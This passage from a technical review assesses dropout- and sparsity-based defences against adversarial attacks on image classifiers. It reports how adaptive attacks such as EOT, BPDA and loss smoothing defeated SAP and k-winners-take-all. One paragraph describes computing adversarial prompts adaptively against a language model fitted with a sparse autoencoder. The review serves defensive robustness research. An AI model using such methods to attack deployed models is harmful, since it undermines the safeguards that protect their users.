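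*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reports the most recent test, on the network intrusion detectors mentioned earlier. The detectors had one to five hidden layers and faced FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD without a random start. In the deepest network, a dropout rate of 0.5 slightly lowered the share of successful attacks, but the 95 per cent intervals with and without dropout overlapped heavily. This overlap may not rule out a small effect of dropout, because the experiments also varied the attack budget and the number of input features. If the intervals pool these conditions, as others in the paper do, they mostly reflect differences between conditions and could hide such an effect. Other design choices had clear effects, with shallow networks that used few input features and ReLU activations resisting attacks best.

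In a small comparison of four simple convolutional networks with similar clean accuracy, *ROBY* (2020) found that the two without a dropout layer were more robust on all three datasets. The paper attributes this to the networks without dropout having more neurons, but that explanation is doubtful because dropout removes no neurons from the finished network.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, are more favourable to dropout, concluding that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones, although attacks with imperceptible changes still succeed. Their method keeps dropout on at test time and averages 20 random passes, which also gives an estimate of the network's uncertainty. But their results on photographs of cats and dogs contradict the claim that these networks are harder to attack. The table gives the share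 of attacks that changed the network's answer at the smaller of two attack budgets.

| Attack | Dropout off at test time (%) | Dropout on at test time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| Repeated steps | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 74.3 | 91.7 |

The pattern is the same at the larger budget. Both columns come from the same weights, trained with dropout before the final layer, so they show the effect of dropout at test time but not whether training with it helped. The random version was also less accurate on ordinary images, which may explain part of the difference.

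Smith and Gal had more success in detecting attacks. They measured how much the 20 passes disagreed, beyond the uncertainty within each pass. This score ranked a random adversarial image above a random harmless one 73 per cent of the time for the attack with repeated steps, but only 56 per cent for the one-step attack. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The attacks were not designed to avoid detection, as an adaptive attacker's would be. Smith and Gal also found regions of the input space where a dropout network was confident about meaningless images, and suggest that attacks could exploit them.

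Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, report clearer gains from applying dropout to the input. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with a random share of the pixel values missing, and dropped values at test time as well. Higher drop rates made the network more robust to perturbations bounded in $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, but lowered clean accuracy, which was 83.0 per cent with 90 per cent of the values missing and 93.9 per cent for a normal network. The experiment does not separate the effect of training from that of randomness at test time. The attack was also fairly weak. It averaged gradients over ten random masks, so at a drop rate of 90 per cent each step had no gradient for about 35 per cent of the values (0.9¹⁰), because they were missing from all ten masks.

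### Dropout inside adversarial training

Dropout has been more useful in combination with single-step adversarial training, which makes each training example with one FGSM step. This avoids most of the computation needed to run PGD on every image, but it often ends in catastrophic overfitting. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes this as a dramatic loss of robustness to PGD during training, while the network still withstands the attack it was trained on.

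Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, followed the process with a simple ratio:

$$R_\varepsilon = \frac{\text{loss on adversarial examples}}{\text{loss on the same images without the attack}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the attack does harm. In a small network for handwritten digits, the ratio rose at first, then fell quickly, dropping below 1 after about 2,000 training steps. From then on, FGSM made images easier to classify, so the network had no useful adversarial examples to learn from. But the network was still vulnerable, because its loss on FGSM examples computed on a separate network began to rise when the ratio began to fall. This is gradient masking, and the training itself produced it. Under PGD training, the ratio levelled off and stayed high.

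Since the network overfits to one kind of attack, a regulariser is a natural remedy. Earlier attempts had failed, and Vivek and Babu attribute this to where the dropout was. The usual place is after the fully connected layers near the end. They put it after every ReLU in the network, using channel dropout in the convolutional layers. A constant high rate makes the network underfit and a low one lets it overfit, so they lower the rate during training. At step t of T, the probability of dropping a unit or channel is

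$$d_t = \max\left(0,\; d_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{rT}\right)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, $d_0$ and r are both 0.5, so training starts by dropping half of the channels, and the dropout rate falls steadily to zero at the halfway point. The second half uses no dropout, which fits Vivek and Babu's finding that the overfitting begins early. The table shows their results for a wide 28-layer ResNet at ε = 8/255.

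| Training method | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-7 (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75 | 28.16 | 0.03 | 104 |
| Single-step | 94.04 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 159 |
| Single-step with scheduled dropout | 82.01 | 51.99 | 45.66 | 187 |
| PGD | 85.70 | 53.96 | 47.23 | 820 |
| TRADES | 87.20 | 56.34 | 50.03 | 1,558 |

Without dropout, the single-step network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, but PGD reduced its accuracy almost to zero. FGSM examples transferred from another network lowered its accuracy to 78.70 per cent. The black-box attack was therefore more effective than the same attack with full access, which is a symptom of gradient masking. With scheduled dropout, robust accuracy came within 1.6 points of PGD training in less than a quarter of the time, though clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower. The gap to PGD training was wider on Fashion-MNIST,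 where scheduled dropout scored 69.51 per cent and PGD training scored 75.18 per cent.

Several checks suggest that this robustness is real. Running PGD for many more steps reduced accuracy only slightly, and large perturbation budgets reduced it to zero, as they should. The C&W attack needed perturbations with an average Euclidean size of 0.71 to cause errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.10 for the network trained on single-step attacks without dropout and 0.88 for the PGD-trained network.

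The robustness comes from the adversarial examples, and dropout keeps those examples useful during training. When Vivek and Babu added the same dropout layers to a digit-classification network trained only on clean images, its robustness to PGD did not improve significantly at any dropout rate. PGD training does not suffer from the same collapse in their experiments, so dropout has less to prevent.

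Vivek and Babu did not use AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year and could change the comparison with PGD training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a different single-step method with the same architecture and budget, and reported robust accuracy of 51.31 per cent under 50-step PGD and 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack. A similar drop would leave scheduled dropout at about 37 per cent. PGD training would also lose accuracy, but perhaps less, since the adversarially trained ResNet-18 described earlier lost 2.6 points between PGD-20 and the reduced AutoAttack. You and Lee list more than a dozen ways to prevent the collapse besides dropout, most of which change the attack's step size, its starting point or the training loss.

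### Corrupted images

Channel dropout and DropBlock are usually compared on clean images. For example, *Channel DropBlock* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of 50-layer ResNets trained to tell similar models of car apart: 92.3 per cent without dropout, 92.7 with ordinary dropout, 92.8 with SpatialDropout and 93.1 with DropBlock. Such small gains on clean images are weak evidence about how these methods affect accuracy on noisy or blurred ones.

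The closest evidence on corruption comes from InfoDrop, a form of dropout that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, designed to make networks rely less on texture and more on shape. It removes positions within channels, and the choice depends on the image. For each small patch of a layer's input, InfoDrop measures how much the patch differs from its neighbours. A patch of sky or fur resembles the patches around it and so carries little information I, while an edge or an eye carries more. The chance of dropping the output computed from a patch is proportional to

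$$e^{-I/T}$$

where T is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature InfoDrop removes only the most repetitive patches. At an infinite temperature it treats all patches alike and becomes ordinary dropout. After training, Shi and colleagues switch InfoDrop off and briefly retrain the network on clean images, so the finished network has no random component.

Varying the temperature separates the effect of selecting positions from that of dropping them at random. In one test, a network learned general features from everyday photographs and then had to recognise bird species from a single example each. Its accuracy was 35.24 per cent without dropping, 35.54 per cent with random dropping and 37.89 per cent at the best temperature, so nearly all of the gain came from selecting positions.

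Shi and colleagues then applied the mildest level of the standard corruptions to Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Corruption | Ordinary training (%) | InfoDrop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.98 | 83.14 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.38 | 69.58 |
| Shot noise | 62.85 | 66.83 |
| Impulse noise | 49.97 | 53.00 |
| Defocus blur | 65.97 | 62.52 |
| Motion blur | 74.79 | 71.76 |
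| Gaussian blur | 78.75 | 77.03 |

InfoDrop gained three to four points on noise and lost two to three and a half on blur. It had trained the network to use outlines and ignore texture, which helps against noise, since noise mainly damages texture, but hurts on blur, which damages outlines. An average over many corruptions therefore depends partly on how many of them are blurs. Adversarial training without any dropout reached 75.30 per cent on Gaussian noise, well above InfoDrop.

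### Dropping the most predictive features

The usual benchmark for domain change, PACS, has about 10,000 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three domains and test on the fourth. InfoDrop raised accuracy on sketches from 70.17 to 76.38 per cent and on art from 77.87 to 80.27 per cent.

Representation Self-Challenging (RSC) is based on the idea that networks stop looking for clues once they have found a few that suffice. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, compare this to a child who learns from a picture book that cats have chubby faces and never notices their ears. If the next book has thin-faced cats, the child needs the other clues. Each training step of RSC therefore hides the features that count most:

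1. Locate: compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the activations in the last convolutional layer.
2. Mute: set the activations with the highest p per cent of gradients to zero.
3. Update: compute the prediction and the loss from the remaining activations, and adjust all the network's weights.

The method has two versions. For a layer with 512 channels of 7 × 7 positions, the channel-wise version averages the gradients over the 49 positions and mutes whole channels. The default spatial version averages the gradients over the channels and mutes the chosen positions in every channel. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) describes an implementation that switches between the two at random.

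In a network that ends with global average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient at each position of channel i is $w_{k,i}/49$, regardless of the image. Channel-wise RSC therefore mutes the same channels for every image of class k until the weights change. The averaged gradient is also the same at all 49 positions, so spatial RSC needs something more, such as weighting by the activations, to choose which positions to mute.

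Huang and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error in new domains. The bound is tighter when muting the features makes little difference to the loss, and they show that training reduces this difference at every step. The proof covers only the layers above the muted features and assumes a very small learning rate. The choice of p is a compromise, because muting too little changes nothing and muting too much leaves the network with nothing predictive to learn from.

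On PACS, Huang and colleagues reported that RSC improved on ordinary training by 5.2 points with an 18-layer ResNet and 4.5 points with a 50-layer one. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) tested 12 methods with two rules for choosing which version of a trained network to keep, and RSC's rank depended on the rule. Under the traditional rule, which uses held-out images from the training domains, RSC came second on PACS with 85.2 per cent. Under the paper's own rule, it came last with 81.3 per cent. On VLCS, another benchmark with four domains, it was fourth under the traditional rule and last under the paper's. The 12 methods did not include ordinary training, so the comparison does not test the gains that Huang and colleagues reported.

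Part of the problem is the benchmark. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) reports that comparisons on PACS are inconsistent and unfair. Some papers set aside a tenth of the training images for validation and others none, and results on such a small dataset are sensitive to the optimiser and learning rate. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* ran the official RSC code five times for each test domain and used these results as its baseline instead of the published ones.

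Other methods choose the channels differently. DomainDrop (Guo, Qi and Shi, 2023) trains an additional classifier to predict an image's domain from a layer's channels. The channels that help this classifier most are likely to encode style, such as brush strokes, so DomainDrop removes them during training. This targets domain-specific features more directly than RSC does, but it requires domain labels. Weighted channel dropout (Hou and Wang, 2019) is more likely to keep channels with high average activation. It is designed to limit overfitting on small datasets, and it tends to keep channels that RSC might remove.

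An experiment by Ding and colleagues counts against removing the strongest features. Their Channel DropBlock picks one channel and drops it together with the channels most similar to it, so that the network cannot recover the same pattern from a near-duplicate. On the car images, accuracy was 93.5 per cent when the first channel was chosen at random and 92.6 per cent when it was the most important one. With a second measure of similarity, the figures were 93.2 and 91.8 per cent, the latter below the 92.3 per cent reached without dropping. Ding and colleagues suggest that random choice does better because it gives a greater variety of combinations. However, their test images came from the same source as the training images, and the rationale for RSC applies to test images from a different source.

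### Why average gains do not stop an attacker

A network can improve on noise and sketches and remain almost defenceless against adversarial attacks, partly because an attack can shift the network's score far more than random noise that changes each input by the same amount. For a linear score with n inputs whose weights all have magnitude m, noise that moves each input up or down by ε at random typically shifts the score by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The worst-case shift is $\varepsilon m n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. If the correct class leads by twice the typical effect of the noise, noise will seldom cause an error, but the worst-case shift is about 28 times the lead. Doubling the lead would make the network very reliable under noise, but the worst-case shift would still be about 14 times the lead.

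Attacks also differ from corruptions in that they adapt to the network. A sketch lacks texture for every network, so a network that has learned to use outlines benefits. An attacker computes the perturbation after training and can target the outlines instead. RSC could even make a network more vulnerable to attacks. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the one strong feature is the robust one, and muting it forces the network to learn from thousands of weak features that an attacker can easily reverse. Whether a strong feature is worth keeping depends on the threat, because it may be a shortcut that fails in the next domain or the only feature too large for an attacker to overturn.

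InfoDrop provides the clearest test, because Shi and colleagues also attacked their networks with PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. AT stands for adversarial training.

| Budget | Ordinary (%) | InfoDrop (%) | AT (%) | AT with InfoDrop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.57 | 94.08 | 86.62 | 86.50 |
| 1/255 | 55.26 | 59.35 | 82.03 | 82.06 |
| 2/255 | 7.99 | 12.41 | 77.44 | 77.41 |
| 8/255 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 42.05 | 43.19 |

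InfoDrop raised accuracy by about four points against the two smallest attacks, similar to its gains on noise, but gave no useful improvement at the standard budget of 8/255. Combined with adversarial training, it made no difference at small budgets and added 1.1 points at the largest. That 1.1-point gain may be due to chance, because robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.26 points across three runs of Vivek and Babu's method on the same dataset and at the same budget.

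## Does sparsifying activations at test time stop attacks?

Defences that zero activations at test time have resisted standard attacks but failed almost completely against attacks designed for them. The two best-studied cases are stochastic activation pruning, which drops activations partly at random, and k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Both make the gradient unreliable for finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist.

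### Stochastic activation pruning

Switching on ordinary dropout in a finished network costs accuracy, because dropout removes strong activations as often as weak ones. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) mostly removes weak ones, so it can be added to a trained network without retraining. Dhillon and colleagues, whose control experiments with dropout appear in the previous section, apply it after every ReLU. For a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the steps are:

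1. Give each activation a sampling probability in proportion to its size, $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$.
2. Draw r times from the layer with these probabilities. The same activation can come up more than once.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each remaining activation by its probability of being kept.

An activation misses all r draws with probability $(1-p_j)^r$, so the probability of keeping it and the value passed on are

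$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r, \qquad \hat h_j = \begin{cases} h_j/q_j & \text{if drawn at least once} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in dropout, the division keeps each activation's average equal to its original value. The table shows an example for a layer with four activations and r = 4.

| Activation | Sampling probability p | Probability of being kept q | Value if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.974 | 6.16 |
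| 3 | 0.3 | 0.760 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 2.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

If the first activation is drawn three times and the second once, the layer outputs 6.16, 3.95, 0 and 0. The largest activation barely changes from one run to the next, while the smallest non-zero one is set to zero about two times in three and otherwise nearly triples. The variances of the four outputs add up to 5.7. With dropout that kept the same average number of non-zero activations, the total would be 20.4, most of it from the largest activation.

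Dhillon and colleagues usually set r equal to m, the number of activations in the layer. In a wide layer, $q_j$ is then close to $1 - e^{-h_j/\bar h}$, where $\bar h$ is the layer's mean activation. SAP therefore keeps an activation of average size 63 per cent of the time, one three times as large 95 per cent of the time, and one a tenth as large about 10 per cent of the time. The network averages its output over many random passes to steady the result.

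The motive comes from game theory. Dhillon and colleagues describe a zero-sum game, in which whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. The defender chooses a distribution π over masks M, and the attacker, who knows π, chooses a distribution ρ over perturbations δ:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\pi,\,\delta\sim\rho}\left[L(M, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In games like rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is generally random, because a player who always makes the same choice loses to anyone who notices. Similarly, when masks are chosen at random, the attacker knows the odds of each mask but not which one comes next.

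This argument does not identify the best distribution, and Dhillon and colleagues chose SAP's probabilities by intuition instead of solving the game. Randomness also helps only if different masks are vulnerable to different perturbations. With SAP, a single perturbation turned out to fool nearly all the masks, so an attacker does not need to guess which one will be used.

### A warning in the first results

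Dhillon and colleagues added SAP to the ordinary ResNet from their dropout experiments and attacked it with repeated gradient steps. They computed the attack either on the SAP network, averaging ten random draws at each step, or on the ResNet without SAP.

| Budget (out of 255) | Ordinary network (%) | SAP, attack computed on SAP (%) | SAP, attack computed on the ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
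| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

At the largest budget, an attack that ignored SAP lowered accuracy by 26 points more than the attack computed on SAP, against which the defence looks excellent. This is one of the symptoms of gradient masking listed earlier. Dhillon and colleagues reported the difference and attributed it to SAP's gradients being noisy and slow to compute. They estimated that a single gradient step on 512 images would take 0.6 hours on eight GPUs with 100 random draws, and six hours with 1,000.

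Making attacks slower is a weak defence, however. Athalye and colleagues argue that a network is no more robust just because attacking it takes ten times as long. The 50.8 per cent in the last column is also only an upper limit, because the attack did not account for SAP.

### Recovering a usable gradient

Both remedies for masked gradients mentioned earlier, averaging and substitution, apply to SAP. To average, the attacker estimates the gradient of the expected loss from k independent draws of the mask:

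$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_M\left[L(M,x,y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(M_i,x,y)$$

This is called expectation over transformation (EOT) because its inventors first used it for random transformations of the input. Averaging k draws divides the noise by the square root of k, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth. PGD then uses the average as it would any other gradient.

Substitution is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which calculates the activations and the loss, and a backward pass, which multiplies derivatives layer by layer from the loss back to the pixels. A layer that rounds its inputs to whole numbers, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which wipes out the gradient. With BPDA, the attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but computes the backward pass as if the layer had left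 its inputs unchanged.

The forward pass has to stay exact so that the attack is based on what the defended network computes. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both passes, the attack was much less effective or failed completely. BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so an attack usually needs more steps, and a poor substitute can make it weaker than using no substitute.

### How SAP failed, and failed again

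Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with EOT in 2018, averaging ten gradients at each step. They also had to correct for division by numbers close to zero, which made some gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9 per cent at ε = 0.015 and to 0 per cent at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracy at the larger ε was still below 10 per cent when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

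Two years later, Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that this attack had targeted a weakened copy of SAP. Carlini's copy left out the averaging over forward passes. A single pass is less accurate, so the copy needed r = 2m instead of r = m to reach the published clean accuracy of about 83 per cent. In a wide layer, doubling r raises the chance of keeping an average activation from 63 to 86 per cent, so the copy dropped far fewer activations than the real defence.

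When Dhillon and Carlini restored r = m and averaged the output over 100 passes, the 2018 attack stopped working and SAP kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. Even with more than 10,000 gradient steps, the attack made the network classify fewer than half of the images as a chosen wrong class. Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network succeeded on 70 per cent.

This was the same warning sign as in the original results, and it suggested a better attack. Dhillon and Carlini kept SAP's random dropping in the forward pass but computed the backward pass as if the network had dropped nothing. This use of BPDA cut accuracy to 0.1 per cent at ε = 0.031. The 2018 verdict on SAP was therefore correct, despite the flawed experiment behind it.

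The attack also shows why the game-theoretic argument for SAP failed. A single perturbation, found with the ordinary network's gradients, caused misclassification even when predictions were averaged over 100 random masks. SAP had made the attacker's gradients noisy, but the masks still shared the same weaknesses.

### Ordinary dropout as a defence

A simpler method is to leave dropout on at test time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, do this in one fully connected layer near the output. They first choose the training dropout rate that gives the best clean accuracy, then raise the test dropout rate in small steps until clean accuracy has fallen by the most they will accept.

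"Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks" trained a network on handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.3 and tested it with a rate of 0.5. The success rate of the C&W attack fell from 100 to 13.89 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by 0.8 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 43.33 per cent of the time against defensive dropout and 77.78 per cent of the time against stochastic activation pruning (SAP), at similar clean accuracy.

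These figures probably overstate the protection. The C&W attack has no fixed budget, so its failure on most images is another sign of gradient masking. On the digits, a test dropout rate of only 0.1 cut the attack's success from 100 to 24.66 per cent, but removing a tenth of the 200 units in one layer is unlikely to eliminate three quarters of all adversarial examples. C&W also stops close to the decision boundary, where a new random mask can easily change the prediction back.

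Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the variance of the gradients, which grows with the test dropout rate and makes it harder for the attacker to find a good direction. They are describing gradient masking, and the standard remedy is to average the gradients over several dropout masks at each step. Their attacker accounted for dropout by using gradients from sampled sub-networks, but they describe no such averaging. In Smith and Gal's experiments on photographs of cats and dogs, by contrast, leaving dropout on made attacks more successful.

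### Keeping only the largest activations

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defence is deterministic. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replace each ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest activations in the layer and sets the rest to zero, where k is a fixed share γ of the layer, typically 10 or 20 per cent. The function ranks activations from all channels and positions together. In the last block of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which has 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 activations, γ = 0.1 keeps 819.

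Xiao and colleagues wanted to make adversarial examples hard to find, rather than eliminate them, by deliberately destroying the gradient. Suppose a layer has activations of 5, 3.01 and 3.00 and keeps only the two largest (k = 2), and the next layer gives the three activations weights of 1, 2 and −2. The output is 5 + 6.02 = 11.02. If a slight change to the image raises the third activation to 3.02, it replaces the second, and the output drops to 5 − 6.04 = −1.04. With a ReLU, the output would have moved only from 5.02 to 4.98. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it, because the derivative through a dropped activation is zero.

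Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps are common in wide layers with random initial weights. Let a layer have m inputs and l outputs, and split a change in the input into a part that only rescales the input and a part perpendicular to it. Let β be the squared size of the perpendicular part relative to the squared size of the input. The set of kept activations then changes with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$, provided that l is at least of the order of

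$$\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

A wider layer reacts to smaller changes. A smaller γ makes the jumps larger but less frequent, which fits the finding that robustness to PGD peaked at a γ of about 0.1. Training still works because each weight update changes the set of kept activations for only a few examples, so the total loss changes fairly smoothly.

In the first tests on CIFAR-10, with γ = 0.1, a ResNet-18 with sparse activations and ordinary training kept 13.1 per cent accuracy under the most damaging of several attacks, compared with 0 per cent for the same network with ReLUs. With adversarial training, the sparse network kept 50.7 per cent and the ReLU network 43.6 per cent. Xiao and colleagues argued that BPDA would fail because the errors of any smooth substitute would accumulate from layer to layer.

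In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined k-WTA and 12 other defences and weakened all 13. Against k-WTA, they first ran ordinary PGD with 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. When they plotted the loss near a test image, it stayed roughly constant over tiny distances and then jumped to a new level, even for changes of less than 0.1 per cent of the input range. This explained the erratic results, because the gradient described only the small plateau around the image.

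They solved this by estimating the average slope over a wider area. At each step, they sampled 20,000 random points around the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and moved in the average direction. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0 per cent for the normally trained network and 0.16 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The attack needed two million sampled points per image but only standard tools.

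Combining k-WTA with adversarial training was much worse than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues point out that adversarial training works only if its attack can find adversarial examples. The attack fails against a k-WTA network during training too, so the network never learns to resist a stronger one. Catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training is a similar failure.

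Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial examples computed on other networks. These transfer attacks did less damage than white-box attacks, which seemed to be evidence against gradient masking. But Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of about 50 per cent robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues did not try black-box attacks that query the defended network directly, and Tramèr and colleagues considered this the most serious omission.

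### Retests of both defences

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) tested both defences on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, as baselines for the channel method described in the next section. It used γ = 0.2 for k-WTA. For k-WTA, the averaged attack was 100-step PGD in the style of Tramèr and colleagues; for SAP, it was EOT.

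| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Averaged attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | – |
| With k-WTA | 76.48 | 59.56 | 50.72 | 16.72 |
| With SAP | 79.13 | 59.04 | 46.35 | 19.98 |

Under PGD-20, k-WTA appears to add about four points to adversarial training. Under the averaged attack, k-WTA loses 34 points, while plain adversarial training keeps 41.90 per cent accuracy even under AutoAttack. SAP does not improve on plain adversarial training even under PGD-20. Its remaining accuracy of 19.98 per cent may also overstate its robustness, because EOT is the kind of attack that failed on the correct version of SAP in the erratum.

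Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, measured a smaller drop for k-WTA, from 48.2 to 30.7 per cent under 100 steps of PGD. They averaged over only 16 nearby points at each step. Averaging 16 independent gradients cuts the noise to a quarter, whereas averaging 20,000 cuts it to less than a hundredth. The smaller number of samples probably explains much of the gap between 30.7 per cent and the 0.16 per cent of Tramèr and colleagues, although the networks also differed. A result under an averaged attack is therefore hard to interpret without the number of samples.

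### What randomness and sparsity each contribute

SAP adds both randomness and sparsity, and Dhillon and colleagues tried several variants that help to separate their effects. To add randomness alone, they applied additive or multiplicative Gaussian noise to the weights or activations of the same trained network. To add sparsity alone, they permanently removed the smallest weights. None of these variants gave useful protection against FGSM. Dropping weights at random by SAP's own rule helped only marginally, at the smallest perturbation budgets.

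Dhillon and colleagues could not explain why SAP worked when the others did not. The erratum suggests that SAP had only appeared to work.

Randomness can provide some real protection if the attacker cannot predict the next draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines defences that use a diffusion image generator to clean up an image before classifying it. The gradients for two random draws had a correlation of 0.08, and averaging gradients over draws, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does, raised it to only 0.17. The paper concludes that EOT acts much like a transfer attack here, since the attacker prepares for many draws and then faces a new one.

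A defender can't easily exploit this uncertainty, though. Averaging 100 passes, as SAP does, reduces the randomness of the output to about a tenth, so the attacker faces an almost deterministic network. Without enough averaging, the network makes occasional random errors. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised defence that misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10 per cent of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the network got it wrong. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 14 attempts will more likely than not produce at least one error.

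Randomness can also make the loss surface rough, which hinders an attack even after averaging over draws. Eustratiadis and colleagues tested four defences that add noise inside the network. For one of them, accuracy under ordinary PGD was 50.6 per cent. It was 49.1 per cent when the attack averaged gradients over 16 random draws, 48.7 per cent when it averaged them over 16 nearby images, and 34.8 per cent when it did both. They conclude that the two kinds of averaging solve different problems. But the combined attack used 256 gradients (16 × 16) at each step, compared with 16 for either method alone, so part of its advantage may come from the larger sample.

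The effect of sparsity is harder to isolate. k-WTA is sparse without being random, but it may have failed under adversarial training because the attack used in training was weak, not because its activations are sparse. A fair test would train the network against the averaged attack. This would be impractical with 20,000 sampled points for every step on every image, although a smaller sample might be enough for training. Tramèr and colleagues allow that some versions of the techniques they defeated could improve robustness, but a strong adaptive evaluation would have to show this.

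### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers study random or sparse activations, but most of their tests are less demanding than the one that defeated k-WTA. *DRIFT* (2025) evaluates a randomised defence with EOT and reports how the result depends on the number of draws, which is good practice. At ε = 8/255, increasing the draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 19 points. The increase from 10 to 20 still accounted for 6.34 of those points, so the attack had not reached its full strength, and the accuracy at 20 draws is probably too high.

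*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) has the narrower aim of misleading black-box attackers who rely on the network's scores. In its tests on CIFAR-10, an attacker who averaged repeated queries succeeded about 70 per cent of the time against an earlier defence that randomises internal features, and less often against random logit scaling. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which class has the highest score, so the method can make adversarial examples harder for such attackers to find but cannot remove any.

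Among the sparse methods, *ConwayNet* (2026) lets neighbouring activations suppress one another, following rules inspired by the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid. The suppression raised the accuracy of a shallow convolutional network by more than ten points under random noise. Patches of 10 × 10 pixels changed 17.0 per cent of correct predictions, compared with 21.3 per cent without it. Earlier experiments have shown that such gains against noise and local damage are poor predictors of robustness to gradient attacks.

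*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) studies spiking networks, whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. In some of these networks, the gradient is zero at most pixels. This makes gradient attacks less effective, but these networks also have lower clean accuracy. The paper checks the size of the gradients to rule out gradient masking. This check can detect vanished gradients, but not gradients of normal size that point in a useless direction, as can happen with k-WTA.

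In language models, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts a component that rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features, keeping only the top k as k-WTA does. Attack prompts computed on the original model worked less often on the modified one, and their success rate fell as k decreased. The paper concentrates on these transferred attacks, but an adaptive attacker would compute the prompts on the modified model itself, if necessary with a smooth substitute for the top-k step in the backward pass.

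## What do attacks do to channels, and does suppressing them help?

Adversarial perturbations make the channels of an ordinary network more active on average and spread the activity over more of them. Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) is meant to undo the second effect by weakening channels that seem unimportant for the predicted class. Adding CAS to adversarial training appeared to raise robust accuracy by two to four points, but a retest found no gain once the attacker targeted the part of CAS that chooses which channels to weaken.

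### Higher and more even activations

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, each once normally and once adversarially. They averaged each of the 512 channels in the penultimate layer over its positions, then compared these averages between clean test images and PGD-20 versions of the same images.

In the ordinary networks, activations were generally higher on adversarial images than on clean ones. Adversarial training narrowed this gap, mainly by lowering the activations on adversarial images. Bai and colleagues think this happens because adversarial training limits how much the deeper layers can amplify a small change.

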